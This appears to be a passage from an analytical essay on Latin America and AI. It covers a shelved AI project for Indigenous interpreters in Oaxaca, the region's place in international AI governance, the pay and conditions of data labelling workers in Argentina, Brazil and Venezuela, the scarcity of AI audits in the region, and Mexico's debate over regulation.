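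The authors also say that a handover was impossible, at least within the project's timetable. The money came through the Feminist AI Research Network, which expected projects to move from a paper to a prototype to a pilot. Estrada, Sanabria and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges and results of aiding in the construction of a Feminist AI Research Network* that each stage took six months. That is very little time to build an organisation among people who interpret alongside other work. Prudencio had similarly complained in the January dialogue that it was hard to find funding for projects focused more on processes than on results.

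Instead of the agent, the team suggested internet forums or group messaging platforms where interpreters could talk directly, and wikis for glossaries and maps of languages. These are cheaper, and a forum might create the community the agent had lacked. But a wiki needs active contributors and a maintainer, so it could fail for the same reasons. The paper does not report whether anyone tried these alternatives.

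### How much the result shows

This was a small study with one partner organisation, which also recommended the participants. All the workshops took place in Oaxaca, and only five of the nine interpreters listed justice as a field they worked in. Groups elsewhere in Mexico might be better organised or keener to take part. Because the team never built a prototype, the study shows something about social conditions but not whether the agent would have understood its users or given them correct information.

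Still, the paper is valuable because decisions not to build a system are rarely published. Trejo and colleagues point out that the literature mostly reports systems that were built, which makes ethical principles look easier to follow than they are. The funding scheme gave the team a reason to continue, since the next stage was a prototype, and they deserve credit for stopping and explaining why.

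The paper begins by blaming the concentration of AI in private hands for systems that do not fit the people they affect, but the project's result complicates that argument. The team was publicly minded, with an Indigenous member and no product to sell, and it still started with two ideas that did not match what interpreters most wanted. Private control therefore can't be the only cause of the problem, though it may make the problem worse, and companies have less reason to stop when they discover it.

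### What cheaper models could change

The workshops took place about eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the technical side of the project would be much easier now. A general-purpose model can hold the Spanish conversations the interpreters scripted, explain a change in the law or draft a contract. AI can also write and maintain much of the software. An organisation like CEPIADET would need fewer specialists, which would make the second condition easier to meet.

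Running the model could still raise the problem of control. If the organisation used a foreign company's service, reports about courts and defendants would pass through that company's computers. The organisation could avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, but it would need equipment and someone to keep it secure. For the glossary, a model could propose terms in the larger languages, but speakers would have to check them. Checking could be very hard for a language such as Awakatek, which has 20 speakers in Mexico according to the Spanish version of the paper.

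Other barriers have little to do with software. Interpreters have to travel to Mexico City for certification exams, and many cannot easily afford the trip. An agent could record that a court had paid late or had pressed a defendant to give up an interpreter, but the court would still have to change its behaviour. Mexican authorities set the rates and run the courts, so they could fix much of this without AI.

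## 2023 to 2026: Latin America in international AI governance

Trejo claims that rich countries write most of the rules for AI, but she appears to have said little in public about the treaties, summits and UN bodies where governments discuss those rules. Her dated appearances in 2023, the January dialogue and the April talk at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, were about communities' control over information and the interpreters' project. She comes closest to the subject in her undated UNAM notes, where she warns that AI could strengthen totalitarianism and calls for political and technical strategies to keep it safe and aimed at the common good.

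Trejo claims that rich countries write the principles, fill the seats when governments negotiate, and own the systems while people elsewhere do the low-paid work behind them. Each of these three claims can still be tested against evidence from other researchers and campaigners, though they do not speak for her.

### Who writes the principles

In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Most came from rich countries, and no African or South American country was represented except through international organisations. Mendes (2024) records in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice* that five years later the organisers of a meeting in Rio de Janeiro still cited the survey when they wrote that debates on regulation had mostly neglected Latin American views. But the survey covered voluntary guidelines, and by 2024 governments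 were also negotiating a treaty and drafting laws.

The OECD's AI principles, also from 2019, fit Trejo's claim fairly well. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that eight Latin American countries now follow them. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico follow them as OECD members, and Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Uruguay as non-members. Only Chile and Mexico belonged to the OECD when it adopted the principles, so the other six accepted a text they had no vote on.

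UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is different, because almost every country belongs to UNESCO. Latin American and Caribbean governments built on it in the Santiago Declaration of October 2023, which adopts all ten of UNESCO's principles and adds an emphasis on regional needs and Indigenous knowledge. Further summits followed in Montevideo in 2024 and Santo Domingo in 2026. The African Union's 2024 strategy is more independent. It treats environmental damage and threats to African values as separate kinds of risk, whereas the Santiago Declaration does not classify risks.

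National bills in Argentina, Brazil and Chile borrow from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by how dangerous they are. Copying a tested text takes less work than drafting a new one, so borrowing isn't proof of domination. But Maricarmen Sequera Buzarquis, writing for the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, objects in *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* that imported rules often assume mature institutions and stable administrations, which Paraguay and many other countries lack. She also worries that officials who weigh risks against benefits will treat human rights as one more thing to trade off against benefits.

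The case that the North dominates is stronger for technical standards. Latin America has few representatives in the main standards bodies, and the 2025 Latin American AI Index says this reduces its influence over global rules. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a position paper from civil society groups and universities in the region, lists further barriers: the work is complex, it requires continuous participation, and the documents are almost all in English. Countries that can't afford to send someone year after year can be shut out even of committees that are open to everyone.

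### Seats and influence

Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to draft the first binding international treaty on AI, a convention of the Council of Europe, which is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. Okolo and Raji report that it had 16 signatories by July 2025, none of them from Latin America.

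This is hard to explain by exclusion alone, because the five governments were free to sign. They may have disliked the text or had other priorities. Their presence at the talks doesn't show that they had much influence. To establish that, someone would have to trace which of their proposals made it into the final text.

Jimena Viveros, a Mexican lawyer, also served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which produced seven recommendations in less than a year, including one for an international scientific panel. In Carnegie Council's June 2025 interview *Empowerment, Ownership, & Agency*, she said the panel was still under discussion and had strong support from Spain and Costa Rica.

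The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. They include experts from Mexico and from Saint Kitts and Nevis, while the United States and Germany have two members each, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the co-chairs as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

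This is the best evidence that Latin Americans can influence international AI governance as well as hold seats in it. Viveros, a Mexican lawyer, helped propose a new scientific panel, Costa Rica promoted it, and it now exists. The panel can inform governments but can't make rules for them or for companies. Viveros treated participation as only the start. She pointed out that 2.6 billion people lack a steady internet connection and 750 million have no electricity, and she wanted communities to have the means to solve their own problems.

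Latin America is also missing from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members study the dangers of the most capable models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) count eleven members in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, of which only Kenya and Singapore are from the Global South.

The large AI summits have drawn the harshest criticism. Sequera Buzarquis says negotiators excluded civil society organisations from the talks in Paris in 2025 and in India in 2026, and that the declarations did not bind any country. She also reports the conclusions of a series of meetings with more than 500 participants: that companies and Northern governments had captured the summits, and that civil society, especially from the South, had a largely symbolic role.

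This testimony comes from groups that wanted a bigger role, and it doesn't show whether campaigners from Berlin or Washington got any closer to the negotiations. If they didn't, closed diplomacy was as much the problem in Paris as Northern power. The North–South explanation fits India even less well, because a Southern government was the host. Sequera Buzarquis says speakers there often used the term "Global South", but as a label that outsiders had applied to very different countries.

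### What Latin American groups asked of the UN in 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Globethics, a foundation that works on ethics, had gathered views from 30 organisations through a survey, a webinar on 19 June and a meeting in the Dominican Republic on 24 June. Eighteen organisations endorsed the resulting position paper. Trejo is not among the people named in it, though several of its requests concern problems she has worked on:

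- a fund for data in languages that AI handles badly, with money from the developers of leading models and management by local institutions;
- use of Indigenous languages and heritage in AI only with the communities' prior consent, under the CARE principles and with a share of any profits;
- public money to keep Latin American representatives in standards bodies;
- shared computing infrastructure and independent capacity to audit AI systems;
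- a guaranteed role for civil society, including the power to request an independent review when risks are serious;
- bans on lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring and predictive policing based on profiling, among other uses;
- a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights.

The groups wrote all this before the dialogue, so it is evidence of what they wanted and not of what they obtained.

They asked governments to ratify the Council of Europe convention and to use UNESCO's method for assessing whether a country is ready for AI, so they were not rejecting the North's rules. They complained that the region has too little say in such rules and that too few of them are enforceable.

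Some of the requests depend on outsiders, since Latin American governments can't create a UN rapporteur alone and would struggle to make foreign companies pay into a language fund. But they could ratify the convention, pay for their own delegates to standards bodies and start sharing computing power without outside help. The groups list weak regional coordination among the barriers to influence.

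### Who owns the systems

Ownership of AI is very concentrated, though not entirely in the Global North. China accounts for 69.7% of AI patents and the United States for 14.2%, according to figures that Okolo and Raji cite. Patents are a crude measure, since a country can hold thousands that nobody uses. Latin America receives only 1.12% of global investment in AI, according to the regional index that Globethics cites.

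For *AI From the South*, Kenzo Soares Seto interviewed Brazilian tech workers. He concluded that Brazil is more than a "data colony" because it is a hub of AI development with links to extractive industries, although it has a subordinate place in the world market. He also found that debates about "decolonial AI" had little connection with how these workers saw their field.

Brazil's state-controlled oil company, Petrobras, runs the most powerful supercomputers in the Global South but keeps strategic oil data on North American servers, according to the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 7* (2026), which is based on a conversation with Soares Seto. So Brazil can own supercomputers and still depend on foreign companies for storage. But a state-controlled company presumably has some choice about where it keeps its data. Moving the data might be expensive, and that expense is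 a better measure of Brazil's dependence than the location of the servers.

### Who does the data work

Seto (2025) points out in *Navigating the Sociotechnical Imaginaries of Brazilian Tech Workers* that skilled developers can bargain because employers need them. The people who label images, record speech and check the output of AI systems are in a much weaker position. In *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) compared 911 of these workers in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela. The researchers posted a questionnaire as a paid task, mainly on the platform Microworkers, and interviewed some of them at length. The Argentine and Venezuelan data come from 2021 and 2022, and the Brazilian data from 2023.

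| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers surveyed | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Data work is main source of income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | US$83 | US$112 | US$70 |
| Earnings go on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |

The Brazilians worked about 15 and a half hours a week on average, so US$112 a month comes to roughly US$1.70 an hour. The hourly figure is only a rough guide because a few people worked and earned far more than the rest. The sample isn't statistically representative, since nobody knows how many people do this work. Models may also now do some of the labelling that people did then.

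Even so, the survey supports Trejo's claim about who does the work and who benefits. Most of the companies that buy the work are in richer countries, and new tasks appear during their business hours, so many Brazilians and Venezuelans start very early. Tubaro and colleagues also cite research on an Argentine labelling firm whose workers had to use the clients' categories and could rarely change them, even when their comments would have improved the results. Trejo criticised human-made categories of this kind in 2020.

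The differences between the three countries are just as important. Many Argentines did data work to save in dollars while inflation reduced the value of their wages, and most had other sources of income. In Brazil the work attracted mothers and other people without a good enough main job. Venezuelans, many of them with degrees in engineering or computing, depended on it to survive. Foreign companies set the prices, but graduates in Venezuela accept them largely because the country's economy collapsed. Better pay from the platforms would help these workers quickly, but it would not repair the Venezuelan economy.

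### Who checks the systems

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, including its data and its effects on people. In 2024 IPIE, the research organisation that lists Trejo among its experts, proposed a global framework for such audits. A panel of 16 specialists had found that the framework was needed because existing audits rarely used independent auditors or considered global effects, according to IPIE's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025). IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the panel wanted auditors to examine the whole supply chain, starting with mining, and to allow for different conditions in the Global South. The panel also found that audits paid too little attention to Indigenous data sovereignty and insecure work, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025). These subjects are close to Trejo's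 interests, but her IPIE profile does not mention any role in the project.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. For comparison, Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite 524 firms in the United Kingdom that sell services for checking AI. That figure counts suppliers, not published audits, so it doesn't measure how much better the North is at examining its own systems.

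One of the audits examined a model that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk of harm. The developers tested five possible targets and chose the one the model predicted best, which was whether the authorities would place a child in a programme involving separation from the family. A child in serious danger whom the authorities had never noticed could therefore get a low score. The model reached 0.94 on a common measure of ranking accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But at its alert threshold, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families.

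The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. An academic centre on another continent had helped develop the model and an international institution had funded it, but a national ministry was responsible for the policy. Foreign dependence and a lack of openness at home both kept the public from learning about the problems.

The authors argue that the shortage of audits is mainly due to a lack of funding, because auditors will develop the skills if someone pays for the work. They want funders to make grants conditional on independent evaluation, which could benefit their organisation, Eticas, because it carries out audits. Elsewhere in the paper, they call state capacity the binding constraint, which fits poorly with their argument about funding. An audit can show a ministry that its model misses children at risk, but the ministry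 still needs caseworkers to find them.

There are signs that the region has the capacity to scrutinize AI systems. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires audited a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in Salta, in northern Argentina, and found contaminated training data. Campaigners also went to court over facial recognition in Buenos Aires. Court-ordered examinations showed that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives the system was meant to find, and the system was declared unconstitutional. The legal challenge required local lawyers and a working court, but no international agreement on AI.

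Funding for AI governance is also partly a domestic choice. Brazil plans to spend about US$4.25 billion on AI through 2028, with less than half of one percent, or at most about US$21 million, for oversight and governance. The Brazilian government sets such budgets, though foreign companies may lobby over them.

### Would more regulation help?

In January 2024, Alejandra Lagunes, the senator who led Mexico's National Artificial Intelligence Alliance, warned instead that "regulating based on fear can halt innovation" in Stabroek News' *Latin America joins global AI regulations race as threats grow*. She wanted Mexico to move from using AI to developing it, including its microchips, and to catch up with the technology companies of the Global North.

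Part of this is right. Google can afford lawyers to handle a complicated new law, while a start-up in Monterrey may not be able to, so badly designed rules could strengthen the companies that Trejo criticises. But Mexico had no AI regulations when Lagunes spoke, and by her own account it was still a consumer, so fear of AI can't have been the cause. She also wasn't against all regulation, since her alliance was preparing a policy paper to lay the groundwork for it. A law could also put its strictest duties on systems that decide about benefits, jobs or prison, and require much less of a small firm with a low-risk product.

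Lagunes expected Latin America to become the world's fourth bloc on AI, after the United States, China and the European Union. The region is probably too divided for that now. In a 2026 index of AI and democratic values that Globethics cites, Uruguay scored 10 points, Brazil, Chile and Peru 8, and Venezuela 3. Governments also want different things. One that hopes to attract data centres may resist strict rules on water and energy that its neighbour may badly want.

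This is a fair objection to treating the Global South as having a single interest, and it applies to Trejo's language as well as Lagunes's. But countries can act together without agreeing on everything. Few can afford to follow every standards committee, for example, so they could share the cost of delegates and translators even if they disagree about data centres. The Santiago summit resulted in a working group, led by Chile, on a proposed intergovernmental AI council for Latin America, and such a council could organise this cost-sharing.

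Brazil may eventually provide a better test of Lagunes's warning because it has both a significant AI industry and one of the region's most comprehensive bills. Okolo and Raji still list that bill as pending, so it can't yet show how a strict law would affect developers.
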